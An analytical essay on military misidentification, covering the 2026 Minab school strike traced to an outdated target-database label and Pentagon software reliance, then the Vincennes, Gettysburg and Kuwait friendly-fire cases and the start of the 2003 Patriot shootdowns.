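A former senior defence official explained in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings as targets, with several layers of oversight, years before anyone plans to attack them. Once a building is in the database, its entry may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike, so most of the scrutiny comes when the information is new. The table compares what happened at the site with what happened to the record.

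| Year | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the naval compound | Military label, probably already in place |
| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance divide it from the base | Same label |
| 2018 | Satellite images show painted walls and a football pitch | Same label |
| 2019 | The school remains | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool, but the target database keeps the label |
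| 2026 | The war begins | The label reaches Central Command, whose officers create the coordinates |

The label was probably correct when an analyst entered it. Officials told The New York Times that the building had not always been a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened. The label became wrong some time between 2013 and 2016, when Iranians put up a fence and nobody in the United States updated the record. When the fence went up, no American made a mistake that a supervisor could have noticed, and a review of the analyst's original work would have found no error.

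The published accounts do not establish whether the building had its own entry or took its label from the base around it. If analysts had coded the whole compound as naval, the label would have covered every building inside the old perimeter and become wrong for this one when the fence was moved. Correcting the record would then have meant splitting it in two, which is more work than changing a label.

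The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Times for the statement that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had been fenced off for at least three years, and Bloomberg found a 2018 satellite image that already showed a football pitch, playground markings and rows for assembly. If the seven-year figure is right, an analyst who examined the old image closely to check whether the building was still naval could have seen that it was not. Perhaps the image was poor, or perhaps reviewers used it only to confirm the building's position, without checking its use.

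Intelligence officers are supposed to update old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency with newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery. There are far more sites than analysts, so the agencies have to choose which records to update. According to The New York Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. When the war came, Trump made the navy one of the most important targets, so planners suddenly needed records that analysts had had little reason to maintain. Records of fixed buildings may be especially easy to neglect, because the buildings don't move and a record with the right position looks up to date.

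### The analyst's note of 2019

One analyst noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

That database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing information in by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An analyst who learns something important in one of them must get it into the MIDB by another route or rely on someone else to do so. The CIA had the same problem with the Chinese embassy's new address before the Belgrade bombing.

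The military has long known about these weaknesses. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. The Defense Intelligence Agency is meant to replace the MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, an agency spokesperson did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

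MARS would not necessarily have saved the school. A linked system could have compared the location in the analyst's note with nearby target records and shown that one source labeled the site a school and another a naval facility, but somebody would still have had to decide which was right and change the label. If the system collected such conflicts faster than analysts could settle them, the Minab record would have stayed in a queue. Even that would have been an improvement, because an officer who opened the target folder in February 2026 might have seen that the conflict was unresolved.

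The account of the note has slightly more support than a single newspaper report, but perhaps less than the number of articles suggests. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times but quotes a reply that the agency gave to Bloomberg, and Erfan credits Bloomberg, so all of these may go back to the same reporting. CNN's sources seem to confirm the account separately. One of them said that another surveillance tool had picked up the changes and that the findings never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

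### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior military officials had received warnings in the targeting system that the intelligence behind the Iranian target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Common Dreams summarised the story. The New Arab describes the warnings as embedded in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, and the commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources attributed the approval to "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The sources also said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

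If they are right, this was the most serious of the missed chances, because the warnings, unlike the 2019 note, reached the people who approved the strike. The warnings would also undercut an earlier, more forgiving account. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) wrote that reviewers who relied on old information could not easily have suspected that the site was no longer military. A warning that the information was outdated would have given them reason to suspect it.

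The warning was not very specific, though. CNN's sources describe warnings about the age of the intelligence, and nothing suggests that any of them mentioned a school. How much a commander could learn from such a warning depends on how many targets had one. If a dozen records out of a thousand are marked as old, staff can check a dozen satellite images before the attack. If most of the list is marked, the warning doesn't help staff decide which records to check, and a commander who wants to start the war on time has to either ignore it or hold back much of the plan. The sources spoke of the target list in general, which suggests that the warning was common.

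Commanders could also have attacked the recently checked targets on the first day and left the others until someone had looked at them. Waiting would have lost the surprise of an opening attack, and the Guard's sailors and equipment might have left their bases by the second day. But the buildings would still have been there, and an officer willing to wait could have compared old and new images of the block. If the database had blocked the release of expired records, everyone would have had to wait until the older targets had been checked.

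The Intercept (2026) quotes Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, calling the strike a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards", and an unnamed government official describing "colossal negligence". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires.

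The speed of the campaign is part of every explanation of the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Central Command's total had reached 5,500 by 11 March. These figures measure how fast the military fired, not how fast anyone reviewed the targets. The base at Minab was a fixed site, and officers had years to check it.

Staff were most short of time just before the war. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, an order for an extensive assault in the last days of February left them far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks, each with a large file of intelligence. It is unclear whether the school was one of them. Even if it was not, reviewers working on new entries would have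 had less time for old ones.

### Optional vetting and a reduced civilian-harm team

Vetting was the standard check best suited to catching the outdated Minab record, but it is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone began the formal vetting process. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

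How to prevent a repetition depends partly on whether the agencies vetted the building. If Central Command never asked them to, compulsory vetting might have exposed the error. If they did vet the building and passed it, compulsory vetting would have changed nothing, and they probably consulted the same database and old images as everyone else. The unpublished investigation may show which happened.

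There should also have been a late review. Albergotti's sources, who included former military leaders, said that people look over planned targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If reviewers see something odd, they commonly send the target for analysis by computer vision software, which can find changes between satellite images taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. The order of these steps is a weakness, because the software is good at spotting small changes across many images but is used only after a person has noticed an anomaly. Running the comparison on every fixed target and sending the differences to people would make better use of both the software and the reviewers.

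Albergotti notes that a fair amount of public information showed a school at the site, and that Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. A reviewer with internet access and help from a Persian reader could probably have flagged the school in minutes, without using classified systems. Targeting staff work mostly with intelligence from their own agencies, so an outside source is a valuable check that does not repeat the agencies' mistakes.

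In a 2019 law, Congress ordered the Pentagon to reduce civilian casualties, and the Biden administration set up a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. According to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026), the programme's teams helped commanders confirm that targets were military, contributed to no-strike lists that included schools, and reported where civilians were concentrated. Hegseth cut the teams by about 90 percent.

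ProPublica, citing former personnel, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm staff was cut from ten people to one. A US official also told Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026) of NPR that the command had only one person assigned to this work. ProPublica adds that the military later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign, so the number may have been slightly higher when the war started. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

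It is hard to say whether the full team would have caught the error. Ten people could not have studied more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and nobody had corrected the label during the years when the team was at full strength and the school already stood outside the fence. But while a validation board considers whether an attack on a naval building would be lawful and useful, a civilian-harm adviser considers who might be nearby, which for a base in the middle of a town means looking at the neighbouring buildings. A playground on the same block would have been hard to overlook. The cuts probably made the strike more likely, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the database.

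### Whether the targeting software was to blame

Within days of the strike, many people suspected artificial intelligence. The Pentagon was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. Albergotti describes staff planning strikes in it by clicking and dragging, finishing in minutes what once took hours or days. Maven can suggest possible targets, help rank them and recommend weapons. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association, senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the Iran campaign.

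Maven also uses Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers find points of interest, and Albergotti says that it scans and summarises documents. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role in selecting the school. None of these accounts links Claude to the Minab record.

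Investigators examined whether AI models or other data software had caused the mistake. In March 2026, officials close to the inquiry told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and attributed the mistake to ordinary human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources also blamed human error, pointing to the analysts who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs for the target lists. He argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since software can take in far more information than people can, and that a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search might have prevented the disaster.

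Bloomberg's investigation in September complicated that picture by citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who listed over-reliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated intelligence and the staff cuts. According to Erfan's retelling, some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence in the Minab file, but it did not. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan writes a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration, and his headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates his own text, which lists AI as one of three failures. A French summary, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, has a similar headline but also lists faulty intelligence and obsolete images alongside the excessive use of Maven.

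Most of the disagreement arises because the reports explain different things. The officials who spoke in March explained where the false label came from, and nobody has contradicted them on that point. People entered it into the database and failed to change it, in large part before the military used such software on this scale. Bloomberg's sources explained why nobody caught the label in 2026. Both accounts can be true, since a person may have made the original mistake and others may have wrongly trusted a program to find it. Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, had warned in Albergotti's article about staff becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs".

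If staff did expect Maven to flag problems, they showed automation bias by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance. A recommendation could have made this worse if the software suggests targets partly on the basis of their database labels. A building labelled as a naval facility would then appear on the screen as a recommended target, and a reviewer who saw both the record and the recommendation might think that two sources agreed, even though the recommendation relied on the same ten-year-old record. Nobody has published how Maven arrived at its suggestion for Minab, so this mechanism is plausible but unconfirmed.

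Palantir rejects the blame. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The claim about the data is fair, since Palantir did not label the school. The claim about deficiencies is harder to reconcile with what some Central Command staff reportedly believed, which was that Maven was meant to find bad intelligence. If Palantir did not think that was what Maven was for, then both sides assumed someone was checking the intelligence when no one was. Whether Palantir, the Pentagon or the users caused that misunderstanding would depend on the contract and the training, neither of which is public.

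CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say the system warned commanders about old intelligence and the commanders went ahead. Bloomberg's sources say staff waited for a warning from Maven that never came. Both could be true if the alerts came from another program, or if they went to senior commanders but not to the staff who prepared the target. Staff may also have seen a general notice about the age of the data and expected a more specific one, such as a warning that the building looked like a school. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because more warnings would help staff who received none but would do little for commanders who had decided to disregard them.

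After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that should rule it out and flag errors that people missed. Erfan, who reports the change, sees it as fixing the gap that the investigators identified. The update suggests that such a check was technically possible, which supports Albergotti's view that software could have noticed the school and makes the existing software's failure to do so look worse. It is not an admission of fault, because companies often improve a product after an accident they did not cause.

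Whether the new checks would have worked at Minab depends on which sources they use. If Maven compares the target record with the unlinked tool that held the analyst's note, recent imagery or a public map, it has a good chance of finding a conflict. If it checks only the target database, it will find a consistent file about a naval facility. Some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any mismatches. This could work well in well-mapped towns, but staff who come to trust the check may look less carefully themselves.

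David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is very likely right, and no published account suggests that a missile was launched without a person's approval. But the officer who approved the strike would have seen a lawful military target, because the record described the school as one.

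### What the military did with the findings

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that it had hit the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen reports that analysts finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and that these pointed to American responsibility. Another of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days how the mistake happened".

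A third stage normally follows, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the imagery and other intelligence about a strike. Cohen's sources said this stage almost always begins immediately after a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July. One US official defended the decision, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, partly because the agencies that normally do this work might have contributed to the mistake. That concern is reasonable given where the wrong label came from. Another source said both could have been done at the same time, and suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

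The official who defended the delay also said that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. If so, the school is probably not the only building with an outdated label, since the same failures could have affected other records in the database. The mistake at Minab was an instance error, so correcting that record would protect only one site. The officers best placed to find any other errors were those still choosing targets in Iran, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the people involved in the strike.

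## Misidentified aircraft on Aegis cruisers: Iran Air 655 in 1988 and a Navy fighter in 2024

A warship's crew can misidentify an aircraft even though the record on their screen is usually only a few seconds old, compared with about ten years for the record behind the Minab strike. The Navy's Aegis system combines radar returns, IFF replies and reports from other ships into a single picture made up of tracks. Captains of American cruisers have twice relied on their crews' reading of that picture and ordered fire on aircraft that posed no threat.

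On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 fighters from the aircraft carrier it was protecting. One missile destroyed its target after the crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

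When Flight 655 took off at 10:17 a.m., the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre, the room where the crew ran the battle. The captain, Will Rogers, was watching the boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where airliners and military aircraft shared one airport.

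In *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The radar first detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". At 10:20 the identification supervisor announced an IFF code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on one of the large screens in front of the captain.

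At 10:21 the officer advising Rogers on air defence reported an approaching F-14 to the regional naval commander and said the ship intended to fire at 20 miles. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around that time, an officer who had noticed the track slowly climbing jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

At 10:22 the aircraft was 20 miles from the ship, and Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. Over the next two minutes, crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24. Two missiles hit the Airbus eight miles from the ship, less than four minutes after he had first learned of a possible threat.

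The tapes recorded an ordinary flight throughout. The Airbus stayed inside its assigned airway, climbed towards 14,000 feet and sent the civilian code the control tower had given it.

### How the airliner acquired a fighter's label

Military and civilian transponders both reply to IFF queries in what the Navy calls Mode III, but only military ones use Mode II. Flight 655 was sending Mode III, code 6760, and Airbus had never delivered a plane with Mode II equipment. But the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100.

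The supervisor saw the reply on an indicator separate from the main Aegis system. The indicator picks up replies from within a certain band of distances, called a range gate, which the operator has to move by hand to follow the aircraft. The supervisor had placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. The weather that morning produced ducting, in which layers of air trap radio waves and carry them much further than usual, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft parked at the airport, though investigators could not confirm this. The main system, which attaches each reply to a particular track, recorded only code 6760. After the announcement, another operator queried the aircraft again and received only Mode III, but the aircraft remained labeled as an F-14.

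A person made this identification by linking a reply from one object to the track of another, unlike in the shootdowns of 2003, when Patriot's software made the identifications. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types.

The label then affected how the crew used other evidence. On the military distress frequency, operators addressed warnings to an "Iranian fighter" and later an "Iranian F-14". On the civilian frequency, they called an unidentified aircraft and gave its course and speed, but Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. Rogers counted the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. A pilot who heard these messages might not have realised they were meant for him, though Crowe blamed the airline crew for failing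 to monitor the distress frequency.

Two other checks failed. The supervisor looked at the list of commercial flights when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen showed it as a single line slightly west of the true centre. Rogers thought airliners normally flew on the centreline, so he found it suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off it.

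Experience may also have misled the crew, because airliners were common in the region but rare among the aircraft that crews were worried enough to challenge by radio. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, and only two of those challenges went to airliners. Yet air traffic controllers in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July.

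Crowe argued that the false IFF reading was not critical because, without it, the track would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He meant this as a defence of the captain, but it is also a reason to criticise the "assumed enemy" label. Airlines had scheduled ten departures from Bandar Abbas that day. If operators treat every unidentified aircraft leaving such an airport as an enemy until someone proves otherwise, they make a class error that puts all of those flights at risk, while the IFF mistake affected only one.

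### A climb that the crew reported as a descent

Fogarty's team could not fully explain why several people believed the aircraft was descending. The gap between the recorded figures and what the crew later recalled grew as the aircraft came closer.

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude and speed | What some of the crew recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, its highest point |
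| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet, 360 knots | Already descending |
| 15 to 16 miles | About 11,000 feet, 371 knots | 7,700 feet, according to one controller |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet, 385 knots | Between 6,000 and 10,000 feet |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | About 7,000 feet |

Some of these memories may come from after the impact. One operator recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet before the launch, but the system did not register that altitude until the missiles had struck and the wreckage was falling. Another said of the same figure, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Someone could easily remember such a figure as having appeared earlier than it did. Misremembering would not explain the whole problem, though, because Rogers and his adviser were already acting on reports of a descent before the launch.

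Another possible factor is a mix-up of track numbers. Ships that share data over a radio link may each give the same aircraft a number, and their computers must then reduce these to one. The Vincennes first reported the Airbus as track 4474, which later became track 4131. According to *Machine Failing*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review* on software and military accidents, Aegis may have adopted the second number automatically from the frigate USS Sides. The old number then went to an American naval aircraft returning to a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who looked up track 4474, thinking it was the Airbus, would have seen the other aircraft's altitude and speed. The article takes this reconstruction from Kristen Ann Dotterway, an Air Force captain who studied the incident. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, also explores whether the mix-up contributed.

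Details in Fogarty's timeline support the idea. At 10:22, as the first reports of a descent began, an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was the naval aircraft, by then 110 miles away and flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. One man recalled that the Airbus had reached 12,000 feet when it was at 8,400, and others remembered a speed of 445 or 450 knots when it was doing about 380. The remembered figures are much closer to the naval aircraft's. Someone who saw 11,900 feet on the wrong track and then about 10,000 on the right one would naturally conclude that the aircraft was descending.

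This explanation fits the evidence well but not completely. The only recorded query came from a different console than the one used by the man who remembered 12,000 feet. The system dropped track 4474 forty seconds after that query, so the track can't explain the readings just before launch. Investigators also could not recover what Rogers and his adviser had selected on their displays. *Machine Failing* mentions a simpler explanation, that operators read the decreasing distance to the aircraft as its altitude.

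### Scenario fulfilment and the design of the screens

Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to consider how stress had affected the crew. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect a certain course of events accept information that fits it and ignore or misperceive information that does not. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, used this to explain the behaviour of the tactical information coordinator, the main source of the reports that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. His console would have shown a steady climb, yet he reported a descent whenever he found a gap on the voice circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

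His conviction probably did help the mistake last, but scenario fulfilment explains its origin less well, because other people in the same room also believed the aircraft was an F-14 and still read its altitude correctly. The operators who broadcast warnings to an "Iranian fighter" gave its altitude as 7,000 feet and then 9,000, and another warning put it at 10,000. Scenario fulfilment also doesn't explain why several men remembered similar wrong numbers, but their having looked at the wrong track might.

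*Machine Failing* argues that later research has undermined the psychological account and that overloaded operators and awkward displays are a better explanation. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read its altitude on a small console display at two different times and compare the numbers from memory. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in one meeting of a few hours, which left little chance to discuss how people would use the displays in a fight.

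An upward arrow beside track 4131 on a large screen might well have stopped the attack, because Rogers could have seen it without leaving the surface battle. An arrow on the small console might have done little good. Crist found that the air-defence adviser could have exposed the error by glancing at the display in front of him, but passed the reports on without checking them. "I had no reason to doubt them," the adviser testified. The computer also needed to alert operators when it changed a track's number, because an arrow beside the wrong aircraft would have pointed the wrong way.

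The senior officers disagreed about how much the supposed descent mattered. Crowe thought it probably had not settled the issue alone, but Crist wrote that the adviser's last report "may have been pivotal". Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked very well and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. All three defended Rogers's decision to fire, given what his crew had told him.

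Crowe also recommended displaying "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which suggests that the crew's mistakes were not the only problem. The Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

More than nine hours after the engagement, the ship was still wrongly reporting a descending F-14 at 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first public statement that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal airway.

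### Equipment that failed without the Gettysburg's crew noticing

The Vincennes crew misread good data, while the people using the data on the Gettysburg did not know it was incomplete.

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it in the Red Sea. On 21 December 2024, the carrier launched air strikes against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser had not taken part in planning the strikes and had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to help defend the ships, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern.

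A cruiser can recognise a friendly jet from its IFF reply or from the position it reports over Link 16, a radio network that connects ships and aircraft. It can also track the jet on radar from the moment it leaves the carrier. All of these methods had problems that night. The IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released in December 2025. Sometimes it displayed old replies, left out encrypted military ones or failed to match replies with the ships' shared radar picture. Link 16 had also gone down repeatedly. Air Force Times reports that it was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time, a little over two hours before the shooting.

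Then the Gettysburg's helicopter came back to land, and the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the launches. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but its own radar was having problems. With less radar history, the crew would have found it harder to recognize an aircraft near the carrier as one that had taken off earlier.

The people on watch did not know that the IFF system had stopped working. Earlier faults had not been properly reported up the chain of command, and because the failures were intermittent, a system that had worked an hour before could seem reliable. A broken IFF set is also hard to notice from its output, because the operator sees the same blank for an enemy missile, which sends no reply, as for a friendly jet whose reply the ship's equipment cannot receive or display.

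A crew can check whether its own equipment is at fault by querying an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the E-2D. If no reply appears, the crew should suspect its equipment first. With a fault that comes and goes, the crew would need to repeat the test often, ideally just before using a missing reply as grounds to fire. A computer could run the test automatically and display a warning next to every unidentified track if the test failed.

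### How two fighters became cruise missiles

Several F/A-18s were still waiting to land, but the crew of the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, which would have made anything still flying towards the carrier hostile or at least suspicious. The crew had also tagged the two jets it would fire on as "unknown" rather than "friendly". An aircraft approaching a carrier at night flies low and straight towards it, much like an anti-ship missile, and the Houthis had been firing such missiles that night.

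An operator or the software then changed the label from "unknown" to "cruise missile". The Navy's released report is heavily redacted, and it is unclear which applied the new label first. Either way, the crew had reached it largely by elimination, which works only if the list of friendly aircraft in the air is complete. A call to the carrier to ask how many jets had yet to land could have tested the list, although accounts of the night describe unanswered messages and conflicting information from the two ships.

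Because equipment also failed, this was less purely a specification error than the Belgrade bombing. With a working IFF system, the crew would probably have recognised the jets. But the belief that everything still in the air was hostile was a class error that covered every aircraft waiting to land. The Gettysburg also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it.

The first jet, set up to refuel other aircraft, was coming in to land when its crew saw a missile leave the cruiser. They thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. Both men ejected, and the pilot heard the explosion just after his parachute opened.

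The second crew was about a minute behind and saw the first jet explode, so they understood the danger sooner. As the next missile turned towards them, the pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea. A missile without thrust loses speed every time it turns, so the pilot's acceleration probably saved them, along with a good deal of luck. No one aboard the Gettysburg appears to have called the missile off.

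At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, a voice on the radio warned the ships, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's lawyer noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, on what others had identified as an enemy missile. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. The launches were only about a minute apart, so even a much faster order might not have prevented the second one.

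### Responsibility and repairs after the Gettysburg shootdown

Investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". His watch team didn't know that its IFF system had failed, but the system had broken down repeatedly in the preceding weeks, and the report blamed Hodges partly for not finding out what was broken. It held that he had been able to understand and reduce the risks from both the faulty equipment and the poorly prepared crew. The Navy had already removed him from command in January 2025.

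The report also criticised people above and below him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* notes that investigators faulted sailors for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

Fogarty had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the Vincennes, where relying more on the computer might have saved the airliner. A general instruction to trust or distrust the screen would therefore have helped on one ship and done harm on the other. Crews need to know which parts of the tactical picture are reliable at the time, and nobody on watch on the Gettysburg could tell them.

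*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, attributes the shootdown to too little training together, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the failed equipment. In a briefing to reporters, Navy officials acknowledged that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and not only cruisers. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting faults in Aegis and was still repairing the software. More than 30 American warships had fought in the region over the previous two years, so other crews may have seen the same blanks on their screens without firing on friendly aircraft.

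### Three F-15Es shot down over Kuwait

This kind of mistake can happen without faulty software or confusing displays. Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, in daylight, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many people took to mean ground-based missile batteries.

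Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot them down. An American official said one pilot had launched three missiles, according to the Journal's account as quoted by EurAsian Times. TWZ could not confirm the report but found that damage to one of the jets was consistent with an attack from the air. Central Command declined to comment while it investigated, and by early December it did not appear to have published a finding.

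If the report is right, one pilot made the same misidentification three times, with no automated battery or combat information centre involved. Iranian drones had just entered Kuwaiti airspace. The F/A-18 and F-15E both carry IFF equipment, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) describes why the pilot failed to identify the F-15Es before firing as the most important open question. The equipment may have failed, as on the Gettysburg, or the pilot may not have used it. Until that is known, it is too early to say whether a machine was at fault.

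Another such case occurred during the war on 4 December 2026, when an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz and its pilot ejected safely. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", and a full investigation is under way (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). On 6 December, the Pentagon announced that "incorrect targeting" would replace "friendly fire" in its official vocabulary (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. F-16 jet downed*). The new term is broad enough to also include the strikes on the Chinese embassy and the school in Minab.

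## Automatic classification and firing: the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that were returning from missions. On 22 March a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April two more missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

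Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April, it displayed a ballistic missile when none was in the air.

### How Patriot classifies what its radar detects

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at screens. As the radar tracks an object, the battery's computers calculate the object's height, speed and course and assign it to a class, such as aircraft, anti-radiation missile or ballistic missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, so a Patriot battery is an obvious target for one. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then follows a predictable arc, so the computers can estimate where it came from and where it will land.

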